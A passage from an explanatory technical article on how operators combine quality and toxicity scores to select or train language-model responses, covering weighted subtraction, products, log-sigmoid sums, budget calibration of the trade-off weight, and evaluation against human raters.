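where each P is the predicted probability that people would give the response that label. A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.0, and one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 3.5. Sensibleness gets triple weight because this worked well on all their measures. The formula includes specificity because sensibleness alone can reward empty replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness. The researchers added interestingness because, as models improved, the other two labels were no longer enough to measure quality.

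LaMDA thus combined its quality scores in a weighted sum but didn't let higher quality make up for lower safety. The same model wrote and scored the responses, so each score took only a few extra tokens to compute. Thoppilan and colleagues report significant gains in safety and quality. However, they also trained the model on 800,000 dialogue turns that its own classifiers had selected, so the gains can't all be attributed to the filter.

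An operator can also filter out responses above a toxicity limit before subtracting. With a limit of 0.35 and λ = 2, the filter removes A, and B ranks first with a score of 5.9 to C's 5.7. λ still penalizes toxicity below the limit, so at λ = 10, C ranks first.

### Scoring by the worst shortfall

Tchebycheff scoring can also select candidates like B. It compares each candidate with the highest quality and the lowest toxicity in the pool, here 8.0 and 0.01. A candidate's score is the larger of its quality shortfall and λ times its excess toxicity, and the lowest score wins. At λ = 5, A scores 2.95, B 1.5, C 2.2 and D 6.0, so B wins. B also wins at any other λ between about 2.5 and 7.6.

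*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, tested alternatives to the weighted sum. Smoothed Tchebycheff scoring was the most robust when many good trade-offs lay inside the convex hull.

The method has a weakness when used to select a response, because the ideal point depends on which responses are in the pool. Suppose the base model also produces a response with a quality of 10.0 and a toxicity of 0.95. The ideal quality rises to 10.0, and at λ = 5 the results become 2.95 for A, 3.5 for B, 4.2 for C and 4.7 for the new response. Adding the new response changes the winner from B to A, even though the new response itself loses. Subtraction doesn't have this problem, since each response's composite score depends only on that response.

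### Products of quality and safety

DeepMind's Sparrow, which could search the web, ranked its candidates by a product. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, sampled eight responses, half of them after a web search, and returned the one with the highest value of

σ(R − R̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. R is the response's preference reward, R̄ is the average reward over a validation set, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the response follows rule i. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

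The table applies the formula to the example with a single rule, "don't be toxic", so p = 1 − t. Only the average reward, R̄, differs between the columns.

| Candidate | R̄ = 5 | R̄ = 6 | R̄ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.35 | **0.29** |
| B | 0.57 | **0.44** | 0.26 |
| C | **0.66** | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| D (refusal) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The average reward works much like λ. When it is low, A, B and C are all well above it, so extra quality adds little to the sigmoid and the toxicity score determines the winner. When it is high, quality matters more. B can win because points with equal products form a curve that bends upward, and such a curve can pass through B while staying above both A and C.

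The geometric mean makes Sparrow's formula more lenient than a plain product. Sparrow had 23 rules. If all 23 enter the formula and a response has a 99% chance of breaking one of them but certainly follows the rest, the second factor is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. A response that follows every rule and has an average reward scores 0.5, and the rule-breaking response can match it with a reward only 0.45 higher. Adding harmless rules to such a list therefore weakens all the others. Using the lowest rule score instead of the mean would avoid this.

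Glaese and colleagues added the two kinds of score instead of multiplying them when they trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning. Because the scores had different ranges, they first rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation. Combining this training with selection among eight responses gave the best results both for human preference and for resisting people who tried to make the model break a rule.

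OpenAI also used a product, but in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind GPT-5's handling of sensitive requests. For a response with helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

r = h × s

A response that fully complies with the safety policy gets s = 1, one that severely violates it gets s = 0, and borderline cases fall between. A seriously unsafe response therefore gets a combined score of zero, however helpful it is. A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

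If h is q/10 and s is 1 − t, the scores in the example are 0.32 for A, 0.46 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.20 for D, so C ranks first. If D also suggested useful alternatives and had h = 0.6, it would score 0.59 and rank above C. This method works only because zero helpfulness has a fixed meaning, unlike the zero point of an ordinary reward model.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and four responses to each. The new training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The new model also learned from different example responses and was rewarded for helpful refusals, so the experiment supports the whole approach but doesn't show that multiplying works better than subtracting.

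### The sum of log-sigmoids

To derive a rule for combining scores, Wang and colleagues define the goal as producing the responses that the base model would give if it gave only good ones. They call a response good on some property, such as helpfulness, if a judge would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the judge prefers it is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's reward and r_ref is the reference's.

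By Bayes' rule, those responses follow the base model's probabilities multiplied by the probability that each response is good. Standard RLHF, at its optimum, multiplies the base model's probabilities by e^(u/γ), where u is the reward used in training and γ sets how strongly the model must stay close to its original behaviour. At γ = 1, the two agree if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good:

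u = log σ(r − r_ref)

With two properties, the response has to be good on both. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the two separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u = log σ(r_help − r_help,ref) + log σ(r_harmless − r_harmless,ref)

The independence assumption is that, for a given prompt and response, knowing that a judge found the response helpful doesn't change the probability that a judge would find it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across different responses. The assumption fails if, for example, people who consider an answer dangerous also tend to call it unhelpful. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because separate reward models carry no information about how the two judgements are related.

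In their example, judges prefer the first response to the reference with a probability of 0.9 on each of two properties. They prefer the second with a probability of 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. Measured from the reference, the raw rewards add up to 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 for the first and −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 for the second. The responses tie exactly, although judges would more often than not prefer the reference to the second on one property. After the transformation, the probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45, so training favours the first by about 1.8 to 1, and a selector would always return it.

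This particular conclusion holds even if the two judgements aren't independent. The first response has a 10% chance of failing on each property, so it is good on both at least 80% of the time. The second is good on both at most 45% of the time.

The transformation changes the ranking because it limits how much a very good score can compensate for a bad one. Log σ changes by about one point for each point of reward well below the reference, but is almost flat well above it. A response that goes from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference gains 2.3 points of raw reward but only 0.009 after the transformation. Without the transformation, those 2.3 points would offset more than half a unit of toxicity at λ = 4. With a single score, the transformation wouldn't affect best-of-N, because it preserves the order of candidates.

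When the second score is a toxicity probability, log(1 − t) can replace the second term. Maximising log σ(q − q_ref) + log(1 − t) is the same as maximising σ(q − q_ref) × (1 − t), which is Sparrow's formula with one rule. Sparrow used one average as the reference for all prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues set a reference for each prompt so that the reward model's arbitrary offset cancels. In their training experiment on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the unchanged reward.

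### How well the transformed sum works in selection

Wang and colleagues also tested their rule with best-of-k, their name for best-of-N. They drew between 1 and 191 responses per prompt from a small version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had fine-tuned on helpful replies. Two reward models of 220 million parameters scored the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For comparison, they also ranked such pools by w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness, using the raw rewards and values of w from 0.1 to 0.9. The best raw weight was 0.5. For the transformed sum, they set the reference for each property to the estimated median reward of the model's ordinary responses.

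A larger model, trained on the same human preferences, scored the selected responses. A response won if it scored above the median of ordinary responses on both properties. Responses chosen by the transformed sum won more often than those chosen by the best raw sum, and fewer of them scored very high on one property but poorly on the other.

This is direct evidence for selection, but it has limits. The models are small by current standards, and a learned judge replaced human readers. Because the judge and the reward models learned from the same preference data, they may make the same mistakes. The definition of a win also matches the goal of the transformed sum, which is to be above the median on both properties. An operator who would accept somewhat lower helpfulness for much lower toxicity might rank the two rules differently. The harmlessness scores came from a reward model with no fixed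 range, so the result may not carry over to a classifier whose scores cannot exceed 1.

The rule also requires a reference for every prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training prompt and trained models to predict the mean and spread of the rewards. A selector with a large pool could use the pool's median quality as the reference, but each candidate's score would then depend on the others.

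### Objections from economics

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to adding rewards. A sum doesn't distinguish a response that is terrible on one measure from one that is slightly poor on all of them. It also gives as much credit for improving a satisfactory score as for improving an unacceptable one. Economists deal with similar questions when they model how much people value goods. Under their Inada conditions, roughly, the first piece of bread is worth an enormous amount to a starving person and each further piece is worth less.

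The paper's transformation follows this idea. With the settings that worked best, a reward r above the threshold of 0 becomes ln(r + 1), and a reward below it is multiplied by 2. A harmlessness reward of 10 becomes about 2.4, and a reward of −1 becomes −2. The researchers transformed only the harmlessness reward, then added the unchanged helpfulness reward.

They used it to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum, using a larger Gemma model as the judge. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

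The shape of the curve affects the results. Without the doubling below the threshold, the model became evasive and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. Keeping the doubling but dropping the logarithm leaves a simpler curve made of two straight lines. That version won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, and it beat the plain sum on both measures.

The plain sum in these tests weighted both rewards equally, so some of the gain might come from weighting harm more heavily, which an operator can do in a subtraction by raising λ. Wang and colleagues tested linear sums more fairly by trying nine raw weights. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

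A selector can penalise only the toxicity above a limit, so the penalty is zero up to the limit and rises in a straight line beyond it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does this with its cost score. With a limit of 0.35, A loses 0.25λ and the other candidates lose nothing, so B wins at every λ above 6. The paper reports that over 90% of responses were safe with 10 candidates, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Its candidates came from a model already trained with the paper's own safety method, so selection accounts for only part of that difference. The paper also describes picking a response at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, to reduce the effect of errors in the two scores.

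### When subtraction is the right rule

Subtraction is the best rule when harms add up across replies and the operator cares about the total. Suppose a selector uses the same λ for every prompt, and its responses have a total quality of Q and a total toxicity of T. Take any other way of choosing one response from each pool, with totals Q′ and T′. Since the selector has already maximised q − λt in every pool,

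Q′ − λT′ ≤ Q − λT

If we choose the response with the highest quality minus weighted toxicity from each pool, no other rule can get higher total quality from the same pools without more total toxicity.

A hard filter can do much worse by this standard. A second prompt in the example could have one candidate at q = 9.0 and t = 0.40 and another at q = 3.0 and t = 0.30. A filter with a toxicity limit of 0.35 returns B for the first prompt and the lower-quality candidate for the second, for a total quality of 9.5 and a total toxicity of 0.60. Subtraction at λ = 10 returns C and the higher-quality candidate, for a total quality of 14.8 and a total toxicity of 0.45. Subtraction does better on both totals, but one user gets a response over the filter's limit.

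If the main risk is mild rudeness in a general chatbot, reducing total toxicity across replies may be enough. If a single reply could do serious harm, such as a threat or instructions for a weapon, mild replies to other people don't compensate for it, and the operator needs a limit on the toxicity of each reply. A log-sigmoid sum or a product suits applications where a response must be good enough on both scores to be useful. Subtraction is easier to run than a log-sigmoid sum because it doesn't need a reference response for each prompt.

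### When every candidate is bad

All these rules except the hard filter return a response even when every response in the pool is unacceptable. The composite score can't be used to detect this, because its zero point is as arbitrary as the reward model's. A toxic winner for one prompt may have a higher score (S = 5) than a fine winner for another (S = −3). The program therefore has to check the toxicity scores separately.

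*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) addresses the same problem for quality. A reward model trained only on comparisons can rank responses but can't determine whether any of them is good enough. Rho and Lee propose letting labellers reject all the responses. The reward model then learns the log-odds that a labeller would choose a response over rejecting everything, so a score above 0 means the response is probably acceptable.

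One selector draws candidates in batches and stops when the best score so far reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of candidates, from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.75 for 32, because the highest of many imperfect scores is more likely to be an overestimate. If no candidate passes, the program can decline to answer or send the request to a person.

In a test on 1,000 film-review prompts, ordinary best-of-N with N = 1 returned 104 unacceptable responses that the reward model had rated acceptable, and with N = 32 it returned 210. Using two batches of 16 with the rising threshold cut the 210 to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The base model had just 270 million parameters, "acceptable" meant positive in tone, and a sentiment classifier with added random noise stood in for the labellers. The test shows that the mechanism works in a simple setting,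 but it provides little evidence of how often it would catch harmful replies from a chatbot.

Drawing another batch helps only if the base model can produce something better. In the earlier case, half the prompts draw toxic responses 60% of the time and the other half draw them every time. A pool of 8 is entirely toxic for 1.7% of the first group and all of the second, so about 98% of the all-toxic pools come from prompts where more sampling is useless. An operator should cap the number of batches and use the record of past prompts to decide whether a second batch is worthwhile.

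A fixed reply written in advance is the fallback that takes the least compute. Adding it to the pool as one more candidate may not protect the user. If the pool contains only A and a fixed refusal with the same scores as D, then at λ = 10 A scores 2.0 and the refusal scores 1.9, so the selector still returns the toxic response. The program should instead send the fixed reply whenever no candidate is under the toxicity limit, whatever the composite scores are. A reply that explains the refusal and suggests a safe alternative, the kind Yuan and colleagues reward in training, is more useful than a bare refusal. The request can go to a human instead if it might be urgent or the operator has staff available.

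## Setting the trade-off weight

An operator can choose the trade-off weight λ by trial. The program stores the candidate pools for a set of typical prompts, runs the selector on them at several values of λ, and compares the quality and toxicity of the selected responses. The base model generates each pool only once, so trying another value takes almost no computation.

### A sweep over three prompts

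Suppose the set has three prompts. The first is the earlier example, with candidates A (quality 8.0, toxicity 0.60), B (6.5, 0.30), C (5.8, 0.05) and the refusal D (2.0, 0.01). The second is a harmless question with candidates E (7.5, 0.02) and F (6.9, 0.01). The third is a hostile prompt with only toxic candidates, G (7.0, 0.90) and H (5.0, 0.70).

| λ | Responses returned | Mean quality | Mean toxicity |
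|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, E, G | 7.50 | 0.507 |
| 5 | C, E, G | 6.77 | 0.323 |
| 20 | C, E, H | 6.10 | 0.257 |
| 100 | D, F, H | 4.63 | 0.240 |

Raising λ from 0 to 5 lowers mean quality by 0.73 points and mean toxicity by 0.183, a loss of 4 quality points per unit of toxicity removed. From 5 to 20, the loss is 10 points per unit. From 20 to 100, quality falls by 1.47 points and toxicity by 0.017, a loss of 88 points per unit. In this range, the selector replaces C with a refusal and E with a slightly worse answer, for toxicity differences of only 0.04 and 0.01.

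The selected responses change only at λ = 4, 10, 60 and 95, so the four values in the table skip one possible result. Between 60 and 95, the selector returns C, F and H, with a mean quality of 5.90 and a mean toxicity of 0.253. An operator with no particular target would probably choose a λ between 10 and 60, since higher values reduce quality a lot and remove almost no toxicity.

The hostile prompt gets a toxic response at every λ. At λ = 100 it accounts for 97% of the remaining toxicity, and no weight can bring the mean below 0.240. It also affects the choice of λ for the other prompts. An operator who wants a mean toxicity below 0.30 has to set λ above 10 solely to switch the hostile prompt from G to H, which is still toxic. Without that prompt, any λ between 4 and 60 gives a mean toxicity of 0.035. It is better to send such prompts to the fixed reply, leave them out of the sweep, and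 report how common they are.

### Deriving the weight from a budget

An operator can state how much harm is acceptable on average and calculate λ from that, instead of comparing rows in a table. Chittepu and colleagues call their version of this calculation Lagrangian Reward Augmentation. It uses a reward r and a cost c from a cost model, but a toxicity score can replace c.

The operator first sets a cost budget, τ, which is the highest acceptable average cost over all prompts. Among the response distributions that stay within this budget, the method looks for the one with the highest average reward minus γ times the KL divergence from the base model. The KL term keeps the distribution close to the base model, and γ plays the same role as in the RLHF formula above.

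Searching over every possible distribution is impractical, so the method turns the budget into a price. It subtracts λ for every unit by which the average cost exceeds τ. For any fixed λ, the best distribution then has a simple form. It multiplies the base model's probability for each response by

e^((r − λc)/γ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Responses with a high r − λc become more likely and the rest become less likely, so this is known as a tilted distribution.

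Substituting the tilted distribution into the objective leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function:

g(λ) = γ × mean over prompts of log( mean over responses of e^((r − λc)/γ) ) + λτ

The inner mean is over the base model's responses. For every λ, g(λ) is at least as high as the best result that meets the budget. If some distribution has an average cost strictly below τ, the minimum of g equals that best result. The weight to use is λ*, the value of λ that minimizes g.

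The lowest point of g can be found from its slope, which at any λ equals τ minus the average cost of the tilted distribution. When the slope is zero, the average cost is exactly on budget. As λ rises, the slope changes at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost divided by γ. A variance is never negative, so the slope never falls and the average cost never rises. This happens because raising λ by a small amount d multiplies each response's share by e^(−dc/γ), which shrinks the share of high-cost responses more than that of low-cost ones.

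Because average toxicity never rises as λ increases, a binary search can find λ*. The program picks a range, say 0 to 100, and tries the middle. If average toxicity is over the limit, it continues with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. Ten steps narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1. If average toxicity is already within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed and λ* is 0.

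Chittepu and colleagues estimated the averages from 2,000 prompts in BeaverTails, with 20 responses to each. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights. They chose a high percentile to allow for some difference between the calibration prompts and those users will send.

They tried several budgets with their 3-billion-parameter Llama model and best-of-20. Costs from their cost model can be negative, and lower is safer.

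| Budget τ | Calibrated λ* | Average cost of best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | budget out of reach |

As in the manual sweep, small weights achieve most of the reduction in toxicity, and the last 0.14 requires a tenfold increase in λ. If the calibrated weight suddenly becomes very large, the budget is probably close to the lowest toxicity the base model can reach. The operator should then loosen the budget or find a better base model.

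Chittepu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in the estimate of λ*. The bound shrinks as the number of prompts and responses grows, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. If rewards and costs lie between −5 and 5, the search stops at λ = 1, and γ = 1, then one term of the bound includes a factor of e^40, which is more than 10^17. Sampling twenty responses per prompt barely offsets a factor that large, so the evidence that calibration works has to come from experiments.

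### Whether the weight is right for best-of-N

Chittepu and colleagues state that the calibrated λ corresponds directly to the budgeted optimum when the selector is best-of-N. However, the theory describes the tilted distribution, which gives every response some chance of being selected, with γ controlling how strongly it favours the best ones. Best-of-N instead always returns the highest-scoring response in the pool, and how strongly it favours high scores depends on N.

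The difference can be large. Suppose the pool is A, B, C and D, the base model produces each with equal probability, and γ = 1. The tilted distribution's average toxicity is then 0.50 at λ = 0, 0.26 at λ = 5 and 0.10 at λ = 10. A selector that returns the top candidate from the same pool has a toxicity of 0.60 at λ = 0 and 0.05 at both λ = 5 and λ = 10. An operator with a toxicity budget of 0.10 who calibrated λ using the theory would set it to about 10, but the selector meets that budget at any λ above 4. With γ = 0.1, the tilted distribution is much sharper, and its average toxicity at λ = 5 is 0.053, close to the selector's. The calibrated weight therefore depends on γ, even though the selector doesn't use γ.

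The budget sweep shows a similar pattern. At a budget of −3.50, calibration returned a λ of 0.066, although best-of-20 with no penalty already met the budget with an average cost of −3.503. At a budget of −4.00, the calibrated weight of 0.605 brought the cost to −4.131, and interpolating between the rows of the full sweep suggests that a weight of about 0.42 would have been enough. Some of this margin comes from deliberately choosing a high percentile. The calibrated weights were larger than necessary here, which is the safe direction, but with another γ or N they could be too small. Chittepu and colleagues advise using an N at least as large as the number of responses per prompt in calibration, because a smaller pool can't move as far from the base model as the calibration assumed.

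An operator can avoid the problem by running the binary search on the selector itself. The previous section proved that raising λ never raises the winner's toxicity score for stored pools, so the search works without γ or a tilted distribution. In the three-prompt sweep with a budget of 0.30, the search would find λ = 50, 25 and 12.5 acceptable and 6.25 too low, and would then converge on 10. Just above λ = 10, the mean toxicity is 0.257 rather than 0.30 because three prompts allow only a few different averages. With thousands of prompts, the mean changes in much smaller steps. The operator should repeat the search whenever N changes, and for a smaller N can drop some of the stored candidates.

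Neither form of calibration protects against rare, severe failures, because both control an average. Suppose nine replies have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of +5. The average is −4, so these replies meet the budget that Chittepu and colleagues set for their Llama model, although one in ten is harmful. The researchers acknowledge that an average can miss such cases. A toxicity score can't fall below zero, so very polite replies offset toxic ones less, but a low mean can still hide severe failures. If 990 replies score 0.01 and 10 score 0.95, the mean is 0.019, lower than if all 1,000 scored 0.02. An operator can set a second target, such as the share of replies with a toxicity score above 0.5, and choose a λ that meets both.

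### Two evaluations that disagree

Chittepu and colleagues compared three values of λ for their Llama model on the 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts: 0 (no penalty), 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2.0. They scored the selected replies with separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models. By these scores, the replies best-of-N selected at λ = 0 were very harmful. Those selected at 2.0 were less helpful than those at 0.6 and only slightly less harmful. For their Qwen model, tested on 256 prompts, the calibrated value was 2.0 and the higher one was 3.0.

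The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the same kinds of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 10. Its ratings of best-of-N replies hardly changed with λ. If these ratings are accurate, the penalty made almost no difference.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Across all methods and weights, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the reward and cost models. A correlation of 1 means the two ratings always rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A judge that mostly rates overall quality will miss a change that makes responses less harmful but also somewhat less helpful. The researchers therefore recommend relying on the reward and cost models for such comparisons.

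This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same judge's harmlessness ratings did rise with λ for three other methods, which apply the penalty as the model chooses each token, so GPT-4o-mini can evidently detect some changes in harmlessness. The change from best-of-N may be too small to affect its ratings, or may consist partly of differences that affect only cost models' scores. The high correlation doesn't prove a fault either, since a bad method can produce replies that are both unhelpful and harmful. Human ratings could settle the question, but the comparison included none. Without them, the experiment is good evidence that calibration controls a measured cost, but weaker evidence that readers would find the replies safer.

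### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Some methods have the operator set a limit instead of a weight. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) bases its method, SITAlign, on Herbert Simon's idea that people often "satisfice", meaning that they pursue one main goal and require only that everything else be good enough. SITAlign maximises helpfulness while requiring a harmlessness reward above a threshold.

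To show that a threshold makes sense, researchers in the paper sampled 20 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. An operator can set a toxicity limit similarly, by grouping responses by toxicity score and asking people to label a sample from each group. The limit depends on how much error is acceptable, because GPT-4 still judged up to one in ten of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmful.

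SITAlign chooses among possible next tokens rather than finished responses. At each step, it considers ten tokens, estimates how helpful and harmless the completed response would be after each, and calculates new penalty weights from the threshold instead of fixing one λ for all prompts. A weight of zero means that the threshold isn't a constraint at that step. The calculation is approximate and the constraint applies to an expected value, so a finished response can still fall below the threshold.

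With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding, a method that maximises a weighted combination of rewards. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness. SITAlign's target was only to win or tie half of the harmlessness comparisons, so the result shows what an operator gains by accepting a moderate level of safety. Raising the threshold reduced helpfulness, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

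Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, apply a limit to a pool of finished responses. Their method adds a safe fallback reply, usually a refusal, and measures every candidate against it. Each candidate gets a helpfulness gain M and an extra risk Δ over the fallback. The program then assigns each candidate a probability p so as to

maximise Σ pM, subject to Σ pΔ ≤ T

where T is the risk cap for that prompt and Σ means the sum over candidates. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves almost instantly. Finally, the program draws a candidate at random with these probabilities, or returns the most probable one.

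With D as the fallback in the earlier example, A has a gain of 6.0 and an extra risk of 0.59, and C has 3.8 and 0.04. At a cap of 0.20, the best solution is to return A 29% of the time and C 71% of the time. A and C tie at λ = 4, and the cap determines how often each is returned. B is still never returned, because mixing A and C is more helpful at the same average risk.

The cap applies to the average risk of the mixture, so a program that draws at random can still return a highly toxic response. In the example, 29% of users would get A, which has a toxicity score of 0.60. For the hostile prompt, if the fallback has the same scores as D, the program returns G, with a toxicity score of 0.90, 22% of the time, even though a safe reply is available. Returning the most probable candidate gives C in the example and the fallback for the hostile prompt, which is safer for a public service.

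Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested the rule on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 responses that people have labelled as refusing or complying. They used Llama Guard 3 to score risk for every method, so only the selection rule differed. The best hard filter they found returned a safe response for 338 requests, and the linear program did so for 419. Most of the difference came from responses that people had judged safe but that the classifier had given an unsafe probability between 0.1 and 0.5. On ordinary requests, where all the candidates had low risk, the linear program, the filter and plain best-of-N selected much the same responses.

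The method can also allow for scoring errors. If no risk score is wrong by more than ε, lowering the cap from T to T − 2ε keeps the true average risk within T. The error counts twice because both the candidate's score and the fallback's can be wrong. With errors up to 0.05, for example, a cap of 0.20 would drop to 0.10. But classifiers can be much further off. In the example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard gave two equivalent refusals toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.59, so at least one was wrong by 0.28 or more. Allowing for errors of that size would lower the cap by 0.57, and the program could then return little except the fallback.

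Poor scores did cause a failure in another of their SORRY-Bench tests, where ordinary language models replaced Llama Guard 3 in rating the same responses. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did the rating, the linear program chose a complying response to 41.5% of the unsafe requests, compared with 22.0% for the best alternative. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the linear program's rate was 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best alternative. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also had to tune T on a small set of examples for each task. A limit is easier to explain than a weight because it is in the classifier's units, but the operator still has to calibrate it.

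### Fitting the weight to people's choices

If an operator has examples with known correct choices, a program can fit the weight directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, used 200 examples to find the combination of scores that led to the most correct answers, then tested it on thousands of others. In one experiment they paired a model that answers questions about images with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, its fitted weight became negative, so a high score from it counted against an answer.

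Their tests covered question answering and mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. For toxicity, people would have to say which response in each pool the selector should return. A fitted λ of zero or below would mean that the toxicity score doesn't help predict people's choices on these prompts, and the operator should look for the fault in the classifier before using any weight.

People also differ in how much toxicity they tolerate. *Beyond a Global Norm* takes this as its starting point and builds a sensitivity profile for each user from PRISM, a dataset in which participants rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For each of six categories, such as insults and threats, the user's sensitivity is

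s = Σ (1 − rating/100) × toxicity / Σ (1 − rating/100)

where the sums run over all the responses the user rated. Responses that the user disliked count more, so a user who gives low ratings to insulting responses gets a high score for insults.

The study's re-ranking method sets its target from this profile. On 200 prompts, each run three times, two versions of the method moved responses 31.2% and 28.5% closer to the toxicity of the response the user had rated highest. Adding safety instructions and examples to the prompt moved them 47.4% closer, but mostly by making responses less toxic for everyone, while re-ranking had more effect in the categories to which each user was most sensitive. The benefits also varied between racial and age groups, and one prompt-rewriting method made the match worse for mixed-race users.

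The profile has a serious weakness, because it depends on which responses the user happened to see. Suppose one participant sees two responses with toxicity scores of 0.6 and 0 and rates both 50. This person seems indifferent to toxicity but gets a sensitivity of 0.3. Another participant sees responses with scores of 0.1 and 0 and rates them 0 and 100. This person objects strongly to even mild toxicity but gets a sensitivity of only 0.1. The study acknowledges that its profiles may reflect what participants saw as much as what they prefer.

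A personal λ would avoid this particular error, since it depends on what each user chooses when toxicity and quality conflict. If the quality score follows the Bradley–Terry formula and a user picks C over A 70% of the time, C's composite score should be 0.85 higher than A's, the logit of 0.7. C scores 2.2 lower on quality and 0.55 lower on toxicity, so −2.2 + 0.55λ = 0.85 and λ is about 5.5. Users won't realistically repeat one comparison many times, but a program can fit the same formula to a variety of choices. Most users will provide too few choices, so an operator can instead fit one weight for each type of service. Personal weights also need a minimum, or users could switch off the penalty for threats. *Beyond a Global Norm* likewise recommends personalisation only within wider safety constraints.

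### Checking a setting before use

Testing the chosen λ requires new prompts and a held-out evaluator, meaning one that took no part in selecting the responses. If the operator picks the best of ten weights on one set of prompts and reports the results from the same set, some of the apparent advantage will be luck. If the toxicity classifier that selected the responses also evaluates them, it will miss any toxic response again that it missed during selection.

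*Beyond a Global Norm* follows this rule by selecting with Detoxify and evaluating with Perspective, but the two tools aren't fully independent because they share Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A guard model with a different policy and training data would be a stronger check, and human raters would be stronger still.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* shows why human raters are needed by comparing a weighted score with people's preferences. A language model rewrote 60 toxic texts in two ways. For the local version, it received the toxic phrases and changed only those. For the free version, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared every pair without knowing which version was which, making 1,860 judgements.

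The study also ranked 30 of the pairs by a score that combined reduced toxicity with similarity to the original text. The local version won 86.7% of the comparisons when similarity had all the weight and 23.3% when toxicity did. The preferred method changed from local to free between toxicity weights of 0.2 and 0.4. An evaluator could therefore have supported either method by choosing a weight.

People preferred the free version for 39 texts and the local version for 15, with no clear choice for the other six. The free version's lead came almost entirely from the 30 mildly toxic texts, where it won 26 to 1. Among the 30 strongly toxic texts, the local version won 14 and the free version 13. Raters' most common reason for choosing the free version was that the local one left too much harm in place, and their most common reason for choosing the local version was that the free one changed too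 much. The study divided the texts into strong and mild informally, so the exact pattern may not recur. Still, the result suggests that a single weight can suit some kinds of prompts and not others, and that an operator should report ratings separately for each kind.

Two language-model judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, also preferred the free version overall but showed no such difference between strong and mild texts. On texts where both they and the people made a clear choice, GPT-4o agreed with the people 67.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 68.9%. However, a judge that usually picks the more popular version will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

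An automatic score can miss a reversal of meaning. In one example, the original text called a comment dumb and told its writer to think before speaking. The local version replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful", which removed the insult and kept nearly every word but reversed the criticism. This version would get the better score on a measure based on toxicity and word-level similarity, but 26 of the 31 people preferred the free version.

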